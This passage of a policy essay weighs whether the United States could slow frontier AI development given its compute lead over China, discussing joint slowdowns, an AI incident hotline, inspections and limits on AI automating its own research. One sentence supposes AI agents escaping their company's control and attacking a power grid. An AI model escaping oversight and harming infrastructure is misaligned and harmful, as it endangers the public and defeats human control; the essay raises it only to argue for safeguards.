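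This is a good argument against stopping alone for a long time, but a weaker one against a joint slowdown, which Katzke and Futerman recommend, or a slowdown that uses only part of the lead.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could delay longer without falling behind than its lead in models suggests, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American laboratory could therefore use fewer chips for research than it does now and still keep pace, leaving more for safety work and for running AI in the economy.

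If China put half its computing power into research, the United States could match that amount and still have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else. Parrack adds that a slowdown might be less of a setback than it seems, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A slowdown would also give laboratories time to protect their models from theft, which could quickly erase a lead.

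The nine-to-one American advantage in chips is a national total, divided among separate companies. If three or four Chinese laboratories of similar size pooled their chips, they would roughly match one leading American laboratory. Washington could respond by merging the American laboratories, but that would increase the risk of a coup. The advantage also depends on export controls, so a slowdown would be much riskier if China could buy or make all the chips it wanted.

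### Could the two countries slow down together?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

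A hotline could prevent an accidental war. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped and attacked an American power grid, Beijing could quickly tell Washington that it had not ordered the attack, though Washington would have to decide whether to believe it. But a hotline does not limit how fast either country develops AI or allow either to inspect the other's laboratories.

Amodei wants the United States to seek further coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to use the threat of throttling China to get a deal under which both countries slow down. The United States can't use its controls as a bargaining chip if it insists on keeping all of them whatever China does. But if it relaxes them, it gives up some of the lead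 that makes a slowdown safe.

Any limit would also need inspections. Amodei's embedded evaluators are one way this might work, but neither government is likely to welcome a rival's inspectors into its best laboratories, since inspectors with enough access to check what a model is learning may also be able to copy the laboratory's methods.

Aschenbrenner's fear of a breakout is a reason to seek limits early, before AI speeds up research so much that a few months of cheating could be decisive. Amodei's November proposals for American legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. If China accepted similar limits and both sides could verify them, a cheater would gain less, and inspectors would have more time to detect the cheating.
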